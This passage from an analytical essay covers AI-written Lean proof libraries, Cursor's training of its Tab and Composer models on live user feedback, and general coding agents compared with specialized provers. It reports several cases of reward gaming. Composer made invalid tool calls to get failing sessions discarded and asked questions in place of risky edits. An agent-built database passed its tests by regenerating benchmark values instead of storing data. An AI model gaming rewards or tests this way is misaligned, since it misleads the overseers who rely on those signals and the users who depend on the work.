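| Fermat, first run | 13 million | 11 days | dozens, comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 |
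| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | dozens |
| Stacks Project | 16 million | – | "swarms" |
| Fermat, second run | about 1.9 million | 28.7 hours | 1,000, early Claude Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic does not give the cost of the first Fermat run, but reports that it used about six billion output tokens. At $50 per million, these would cost $300,000, excluding input tokens and the earlier failed attempts. In the Xena blog post *FLT* (2026), Buzzard noted that he had £1 million to run his own project for five years and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. Smaller results can cost far less. Anthropic reports that its researchers formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions.

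OpenAI's October release was a different kind of project, since its 722 papers were mostly meant to present new mathematics. Sources disagree about how many came with Lean code. In a Xena Project post, Buzzard counts 290, or 40 percent, but the post's introduction gives around 45 percent, and Quanta Magazine reports about a third. Excluding papers whose code doesn't state the main theorem lowers the share to 35 percent, which might explain Quanta's figure.

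### What independent experts concluded

Buzzard tested the Fermat code. His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. The proof passed on that machine, though it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and concluded that machine-written proofs were now robust enough to build on. He also wrote that the proof added essentially nothing to mathematics, because number theorists were already sure the theorem was true.

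Experts have also accepted Axiom's work. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine that the company had "done impressive things". But the statement of the classification is harder to check than its proof. The statement comes from the AI-written library Tau Ceti, and its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no family. He thought the best evidence for the definitions was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. This makes sense because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

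Experts are much less positive about what the code is worth. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven specialists in formal proof, including Avigad, Buzzard and Commelin (2026), argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it, and that the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value". Their best evidence is a project on sphere packing. In February, the startup Math, Inc. produced a formal proof of results that a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The team tried to clean up the machine-written code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw the code away. They then wrote their own version with a lot of help from AI.

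Buzzard's two judgments are compatible. The Fermat proof has many layers, each relying on the ones below, so its theorems can support further proofs. But another mathematician may need a more general theorem or a different definition.

### From 11 days to 30 hours

The second Fermat run looks like the sort of acceleration a flywheel should produce. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how the 1,000 agents finished without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team. Eleven days is 264 hours, so the speed-up divides into two factors:

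```text
264 hours / 28.7 hours ≈ 9.2 ≈ 3 × 3.1
```

The factor of 3 comes from using fewer tokens, and the factor of 3.1 comes from producing them faster, at about 70 million an hour instead of 23 million.

Much of the faster output probably came from using more agents and better infrastructure, which a company can buy without improving its model. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the new run, each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database, and one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers.

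It is harder to say why the agents needed fewer tokens, but a stronger general model is a plausible reason. Other users have noticed the same trend. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write that they needed special workflows to formalize their papers in February and March. By November these were largely unnecessary, and a basic set of prompts was enough for a self-contained paper of up to 150 pages, as long as Mathlib covered the background.

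The second team also started with more help. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove, which were the final theorem and 59 milestones along the way. It also supplied the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The first team had to write most of its own statements. The milestones also did part of Prove2Me's job, since they divided the proof into pieces before the agents began. Martin calls the run a "toy experiment", and it doesn't show that the newer model could have repeated the original task from the same starting point in 30 hours. (The first run had some help too, because code from failed attempts made up about 7 percent of its final proof, leaving out boilerplate.)

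Coordination had already made a large difference in August. In Anthropic's early attempts, agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, and the company credits its later success to the switch to Prove2Me. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in long formalizations, where the meaning of statements drifts, dependencies get tangled, and a repair in one place breaks work elsewhere. In their system, LeanMarathon, agents first review the target statements, and then other agents prove the pieces in parallel.

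The remaining possibility is training on formal data. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said whether Fable 5.2 was trained on the first Fermat proof, which had been public on GitHub for two months. The agents couldn't download that proof during the run because they had no internet access, but the model could still have memorized parts of it in training. The new proof is only a seventh as long, so the agents didn't simply reproduce the old one.

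Anthropic could separate these causes fairly easily. It could run both models with the same tools and starting material, then repeat the test without the 47 lemmas. To measure the effect of training, it would need two copies of one model, only one of which had trained on the earlier proof. For now, the best-supported causes are better models, better coordination and reused work, none of which requires a loop of verified training data.

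### Do the libraries enter training?

No public statement seems to show that Anthropic or Axiom trained a model on any of these libraries. Anthropic presents the Fermat proof as a way to check mathematics and lighten the work of referees, and doesn't mention training on it. Axiom doesn't appear to have disclosed which models its agents run on for the finite simple groups or the Stacks Project. The agents could be using Axiom's own prover, a general model from another company, or both. If another company's model writes most of the formal code, the libraries are weak evidence about Axiom's own training.

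The companies may use the data without saying so, since they have commercial reasons not to describe their training. Axiom does use its Lean checker to train models. Menlo's claim about Axiom's enormous store of verified data dates from March, months before these projects, so it must refer mainly to other material.

The Stacks Project could be particularly useful for training translation models, because permanent tags link its Lean declarations to the corresponding passages in the original text and could supply thousands of matched pairs. But people have checked only part of the library for faithfulness. Axiom divides it into StacksCore, which holds code that a person has compared with the text and brought up to Mathlib's standards, and StacksFrontier, which holds agents' code that nobody has reviewed in this way. An unconfirmed post on the Chinese site Sina, 知识引力场's *AI写出1600万行数学代码* (2026),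 puts the closely reviewed share at about 0.2 percent, or 32,000 lines.

According to Latent Space, Axiom was seven months old when its system solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, eight of them within the time limit. Each problem is worth 10 points, so those eight would score 80 without partial credit. The top undergraduates scored 110 and DeepSeek's system 103. Some people take Axiom's result as proof that its training works, but Latent Space points out that nobody knows what the undergraduates or DeepSeek's system would have scored with more time.

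The last four solutions therefore show what the system could do with extra time, and perhaps extra search. More computing per problem doubled AlphaProof's score on older Putnam problems, which suggests how much extra time and search can matter. Latent Space describes reinforcement learning with a Lean checker as part of Axiom's approach, so verified data may well have helped. But Axiom hasn't published a comparison with the same system before that training, or after fewer cycles of it. The libraries of autumn 2026 can't have contributed, because they didn't exist yet.

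In the same podcast, Hong suggested that the largest AI companies were not training their models to write Lean proofs directly. If she was right about Anthropic, a model without that training wrote the Fermat proof a few months later. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the model's training to confirm or rule this out.

### How much later projects reuse

Mathlib is the best example of a library whose value compounds as later work imports it. All the large projects of 2026 build on it, and Axiom acknowledges that its work on the Stacks Project was only possible because people had spent years developing Mathlib. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib as his main reason for using Lean.

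The first Fermat proof also reused other human work. It includes 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of the theorem for a class of exponents called regular primes. Buzzard notes that the main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upward and that the earlier formalization covers the smaller ones.

There are fewer examples of machine-written code that supports later machine-written code. The second Fermat run reused 47 lemmas and some definitions from the first. The file that states Axiom's classification theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, in over 900 files. That equals only 0.6 percent of the length of the finished proof, though the proof itself may import more. Resolution's follow-up work on singular learning theory is another example, but there too the same team wrote both the library and the extension.

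Axiom says that it organized its finite simple groups code around one theorem but designed its Stacks library for reuse. It invites outsiders to review and improve the Stacks library, and hopes to move as much of it as is reasonable into Mathlib. The library had been public for only a month by early December, so it is too soon to know whether many people will build on it.

Anthropic's two Fermat runs show why lines of code don't measure reusable content. The second run proved the same theorem with a seventh of the code, and the shorter proof is easier to store, compile and study. The first proof's total also included about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate.

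Anthropic reports 29,511 theorems in the main graph of the first proof and about 533,000 supporting lemmas that are local to individual proof files. So about 95 percent of the proved statements serve only the proof they sit in. Someone could extract a useful lemma, but would have to find it first. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the project has 2.05 million declarations, but that total doesn't show how many would be useful to anyone else.

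Machine-written projects also use more code per page of mathematics. The classification has about 2,900 lines per page of the original proof and the Stacks Project about 2,100, while the human-written formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture has about 400. The comparison is rough, because some mathematics is harder to formalize and authors leave out different amounts of detail, but it fits the earlier evidence that AI systems write long proofs.

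Even a well-written theorem may be too narrow to reuse. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare parts of the first proof with the papers it follows. They found no mathematical errors, but some intermediate results apply only to Frey curves, which mathematicians construct from a supposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. These results have no use elsewhere, because no counterexample exists. Anthropic also says that the proof establishes its deepest ingredients only in the special cases it needs, and that the code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

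A better measure of compounding would be the share of a new proof that comes from each earlier library. Lean records which theorems a proof depends on, and much of the code is public, so outsiders could calculate this. They would also need to test how much longer the new project takes without those imports, because a single imported theorem might save months of work, far more than thousands of trivial ones.

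### Public libraries help rivals

Anthropic's Fermat proof, Axiom's two libraries and OpenAI's Lean files are on GitHub, and Google DeepMind offers a bulk catalog of its AI-written formalizations. Competitors can import these theorems or use the proofs as training data, subject to license terms. They can also check the proofs in Lean themselves instead of trusting the company that wrote them, so the data is as useful to them as it is to its owner.

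This weakens Menlo's argument that Axiom's flywheel gives it an advantage nobody else can copy. A published library may still help its maker by attracting customers and contributors, or by encouraging others to adopt its definitions. If outsiders clean up StacksFrontier, Axiom gets better code without paying for all of the work, but its competitors get the same code.

A company can still keep its failed proofs, agents' reasoning, rejected statements and records of which approaches worked private. These may be more valuable for training than the final files because they show how to recover from mistakes and choose the next step. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a prover on pairs of failed and successful proofs, which a finished library wouldn't contain. Axiom's unpublished data may therefore give it an advantage, but the size of its public libraries doesn't indicate how large. The 47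 lemmas that Anthropic reused in November came from a proof that had been public since September, so a competitor could have started from them too.

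## Observation: coding products that learn from their users

Coding products run a different flywheel, in which users' reactions to a model's code supply the training signal and nobody has to write a formal statement. Competitors can't download the daily work of another company's customers as they can a public Lean library. The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, has described two such loops, including how often it retrains its models and some of the gains.

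### How a keystroke becomes a reward

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, a model either shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key, or shows nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. That is more than the 241 million proofs STP generated over its 48-cycle run, though many requests don't lead to a visible suggestion.

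The software first has to record how users react to each suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of the loop, built on an editor called Continue. Pressing Tab counts as acceptance. Making a different edit, or not pressing Tab within ten seconds, counts as rejection. The system therefore records a rejection when a programmer spends 12 seconds reading a good suggestion before accepting it.

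The next step is to turn reactions into rewards. In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, then:

```text
expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15 on average. The model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. Cursor's real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

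GitHub's Copilot solved the same problem in 2022 with a separate filter. A small statistical model used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, to score each new one, and Copilot skipped those that scored below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions, using a standard reinforcement learning rule called the policy gradient:

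```text
change in weights ∝ average of [reward × gradient of log(probability of the action)]
```

This makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized ones less likely. The average has to be over actions that the current model took, so after each update Cursor needs users' reactions to the new model. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

User feedback of this kind is therefore a poor basis for updating the model a month later, so this loop depends more on a constant flow of users than on an accumulated dataset. Lean proofs, by contrast, remain valid however often the prover changes, so a developer can accumulate them.

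The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both changes are relative and the number of requests is the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would show 790, and users would accept about 303. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. That makes the product much less distracting, but it isn't evidence that the model could write harder code, because the model mainly learned when to show nothing.

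### Training an agent on live sessions

Cursor's Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor started from an open-source model, trained it until it was useful enough to release, and then specialized it to fit how people used Cursor. Much of this training happens in simulated coding environments, where a program can test the result.

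A simulation can reproduce a computer fairly well, but not the person directing the agent. To close that gap, Cursor also trains Composer on live sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

1. Cursor gives users the current version and records their responses.
2. Its software collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
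3. The training system adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of benchmarks, to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent.

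These results come from real users, so they are better evidence of the product's usefulness than a benchmark would be. But the gains in quality are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't compare live training with the same amount of extra training in simulations. They also don't report how many cycles it took to get the gains. At one every five hours, Cursor could run 33 cycles in a week, so the average gain per cycle may have been a small fraction of a percent.

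Composer found ways to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding every session in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because discarded sessions carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those sessions as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is sometimes the right response, just as showing nothing is sometimes right for Tab, but the reward did nothing to discourage more of them. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

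Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more trouble getting away with such tricks in live use than in a simulation, because users who want their work done will react badly. Both cases partly support this, since Cursor caught them. But users typically respond to an edit within an hour. If someone finds a security hole three months later, it is too late to affect the reward for the session that produced it.

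As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects to get feedback less often, though each piece of feedback will be more informative because the user will be judging a finished result. The amount of code agents write could therefore grow much faster than the number of human judgments about it.

### Permission to train on sessions

Companies generally have different policies for training on individuals' and businesses' data. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and Claude Code sessions from individual accounts unless the user opted out. The change didn't apply to business or API customers. At the time, OpenAI could also train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, and it excluded business and API data by default. GitHub moved to an opt-out system for individual Copilot plans in spring 2026 and exempted its Business and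 Enterprise plans. Companies revise these terms often, so they may have changed since.

Under terms like these, the available sessions come disproportionately from individuals. Large companies' private codebases would be some of the most realistic training material, but those companies have the strongest reasons to keep their code out of training, and they usually have contracts that exclude it.

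### Sales that pay for the next model

A successful product can improve its model even if every customer opts out of training. The company spends the revenue on computing power and researchers, and the next model attracts more customers. Latent Space points out that Anthropic's focus on coding and business customers looked like a niche strategy in 2024 and seemed prescient by mid-2026.

This loop has its own growth ratio, the extra profit that each dollar of research eventually brings in. If that profit is more than a dollar, the loop can pay for its own expansion, and if it is less, the loop needs investors. Hong's plan to train on free mathematics and sell verification to chip and software companies would be a revenue loop too.

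Training a specialized model can also cut costs. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost an average of $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. That is an especially expensive way to run Claude, but a company could use savings of that size to lower its prices or spend more on training.

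Revenue makes the effect of user data hard to measure from outside the company. If a popular coding model improves quickly, the cause could be feedback from its users or a larger training run funded by their subscriptions.

### A database that saved nothing

A signal from tests or from users can miss a serious fault. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. Their system repeatedly redesigned a store, tested whether it returned the right values, and measured its speed. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster and still passed the correctness tests.

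A reviewer was surprised to find a random-number generator in the code that was supposed to read data. The benchmark had calculated each value from its key and a small seed, so the agent's database stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on request. In one of the project's sample specifications, 250 million values of 100 bytes each would fill 25 gigabytes, far above the memory limit of 8 gigabytes, while the seeds would fill only 4. But the database could not have returned data that a customer had saved, such as an address or a photograph.

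*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to separate two problems. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Here, nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. The benchmark used predictable values, unlike real customers. More realistic test data would close the model gap in this case but wouldn't add the missing requirement.

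A formal proof helps only if its specification covers the missing case. Suppose the specification requires the store to return the last value saved under each key, whatever bytes that value contains. The trick then fails, because 16 bytes can't encode every possible 100-byte value. If the specification instead allows only values from the benchmark's generator, the trick is provably correct. Even the first specification doesn't cover power cuts, so a store that loses everything when it restarts could satisfy it.

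Proofs also don't stop an agent from fitting its code to a speed test. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) describes a formally verified database engine that gives correct answers on any database but gets some of its speed from the way a standard benchmark numbers its rows.

Tests and proofs can work well together when they check different things. In the Lean compression library lean-zip, agents repeatedly tried to make the code faster while Lean checked that decompression still returned the original data. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, versus 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust. Other libraries were still faster, but the proof let the agents try aggressive changes without anyone inspecting each one for lost data.

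Users can notice problems that no test or specification covers, such as a change that works but doesn't fit the rest of the project. These problems are common. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), experienced open-source maintainers wrote criteria for code they would merge. When the benchmark was released in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, writes that models still have trouble inferring what users want and respecting unstated constraints.

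Acceptance is a weaker signal than a maintainer's review, though. A user may accept code after a quick glance, or keep it because nothing has gone wrong yet. They may also reject good code after changing their mind about the feature.

### The two loops compared

| | Verified data | Data from a coding product |
|---|---|---|
| Source of problems | Textbooks, competitions, existing code, or problems written by a model | Whatever users are working on |
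| Cost per item | From almost nothing for an easy proof to hundreds of dollars for a hard one | Very little, because users do the judging as they work |
| Reliability of the signal | Very high for the proof, much lower for whether the statement is right | Noisy, and it misses faults that appear later |
| Relevance to what people want | Low unless someone chooses useful statements | High, though users sometimes accept bad code |
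| Limit on volume | Compute, and new problems of suitable difficulty | The number of users and how often they respond |
| Privacy | No concern for public mathematics, a serious one for customers' code | A serious concern that depends on consent and contracts |
| Ease of copying | Easy once the proofs are public | The method is easy to copy, but the users are not |
| Evidence of gain per cycle | Measured for up to about 200 cycles, with gains that slow down | Small gains over an unstated number of cycles |

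Menlo's argument about an advantage that rivals can't copy fits Cursor better than Axiom. RLinf's open version makes the method available to anyone, but a new company would still have to attract users. A company with enough computing power, however, can produce proofs without any customers.

The cost of a hard proof is falling but still substantial. *AutoformBench* (2026) examined 20 advanced formalization problems that Claude Code finished and a simpler agent setup did not. The median cost per problem was $56 with Claude Code and $120 with the simpler setup. The difference would probably be smaller on a fair sample of problems, since the simpler setup failed on all of these. In 18 of the 20 cases, both agents followed the same mathematical plan, but the simpler one stopped with one or two gaps left in the proof.

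Researchers are also trying to make verified problems more like real programming. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) had agents solve programming puzzles in Rust, translated the solutions into Lean, and had another agent write statements about them, some meant to be true and others false. This produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate statements without expert labeling. In a sample of 2,000 statements, their prover proved 52.7 percent within 30 minutes each.

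Ganguly and colleagues propose using the checker's verdicts on these statements as rewards but have not yet trained a model this way. The statements include practical details such as arithmetic overflow, which textbook exercises often leave out. But they concern puzzles and properties that a model chose, not the software that customers need.

### General coding agents against specialized provers

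If verified data gives its owner a large advantage, a prover trained on it should beat a general coding model that has only been given access to Lean. Several groups tested this in 2026, and the general models usually did at least as well.

The closest comparison is on the 2025 Putnam. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connected Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to Lean and to tools for finding theorems. The system solved all 12 problems without extra training. Axiom's system also solved 12, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and Harmonic's Aristotle 10.

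Numina-Lean-Agent had a budget of roughly $50 for most problems, $300 for one hard problem and $1,000 for the hardest. It worked on one thing at a time but was still faster than Axiom's system on seven of the 12 problems. The hardest problem took it 34 hours, compared with less than nine for Axiom's system. The two systems may have used very different amounts of computing, so the times don't show which is more efficient.

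Claude also had help from other general models. One tool used Gemini 3 Pro to write a proof in ordinary language, check it three times and revise it, for up to 20 rounds. The system solved 11 problems with this tool and four without it. To solve the last problem, Liu and colleagues gave the central lemma to a separate agent, which received hints from GPT-5.2. Most of the difference therefore came from better informal reasoning, which Claude then translated into Lean.

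General agents can also do work that many provers can't. While formalizing a recent paper on inequalities with two human experts, Numina-Lean-Agent detected and corrected some incorrect statements. This ability would help a flywheel that needs new statements, as long as the agent doesn't weaken them.

EasyProver, a newer prover built by Ganguly and colleagues, uses Claude Fable 5 with no additional training. It proved 669 of the 672 problems on PutnamBench, where Seed-Prover 1.5 had reached 87.9 percent, and it settled every Verina task. To prevent cheating, it doesn't let its agents change the statement they are trying to prove. The search takes a lot of compute, since the hardest proofs needed more than 300 agents, but the results leave little room for a specialized model to do better on these benchmarks.

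The results on verified code are similar. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 tasks in which a model writes a specification and a program in Lean, along with proofs about both. When its developers introduced it, the best systems completed one task. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5, and the best completed 59. Errors in 80 of the benchmark's human-written specifications, which its developers have confirmed, limited the scores. On tasks without such errors, the three agents succeeded 75 to 96 percent of the time. In a preliminary comparison of proof writing on CLEVER and Verina, agents based on Claude Code did best, Aristotle came close, and specialized models that write a whole proof at once did far worse.

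Specialized training still helps under some conditions. Sosso and colleagues cite an experiment in which the trained prover Goedel-Code-Prover completed 54.0 percent of CLEVER's correctness proofs, while leading general models completed at most 23.6 percent. On *MathAdv* (2026), another benchmark, Goedel-Prover-V2 came first with 21.9 percent, and general models such as GPT-5.4 did only modestly well at writing Lean proofs. The top two systems both used Lean feedback during search, so some of their lead may come from the search rather than the training. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) notes that trained provers do well mainly on benchmarks like miniF2F and generalize poorly to broader ones.

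How a model works with Lean therefore matters a great deal. Yao found that general models did much better on verified code when they could search Mathlib and revise their work over many calls. A small trained prover may beat a large general model when each must write a proof in one attempt, but lose once the general model can plan, look things up and fix its errors. The trained prover might also improve with the same tools, but most of these comparisons don't test that.

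They do show that a customer can get excellent formal proofs from a general model without building a flywheel of verified data, as Anthropic's Fermat proof also suggests. If these models became good at Lean through coding practice, then skill has transferred from ordinary programming to formal proof, the reverse of the transfer that Menlo reported.

None of this shows that formal data is useless. "Without extra training" means only that the researchers added none. Mathlib and many machine-written proofs are public, so the general models were probably trained on some Lean, and their developers may also have used Lean as a checker in reinforcement learning. Hong doubts they did, but she runs a competitor and wouldn't necessarily know. If a company did train its general model this way, verified data would be partly responsible for the model's success, and the comparison would show only that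 the data works well as part of a larger training program.
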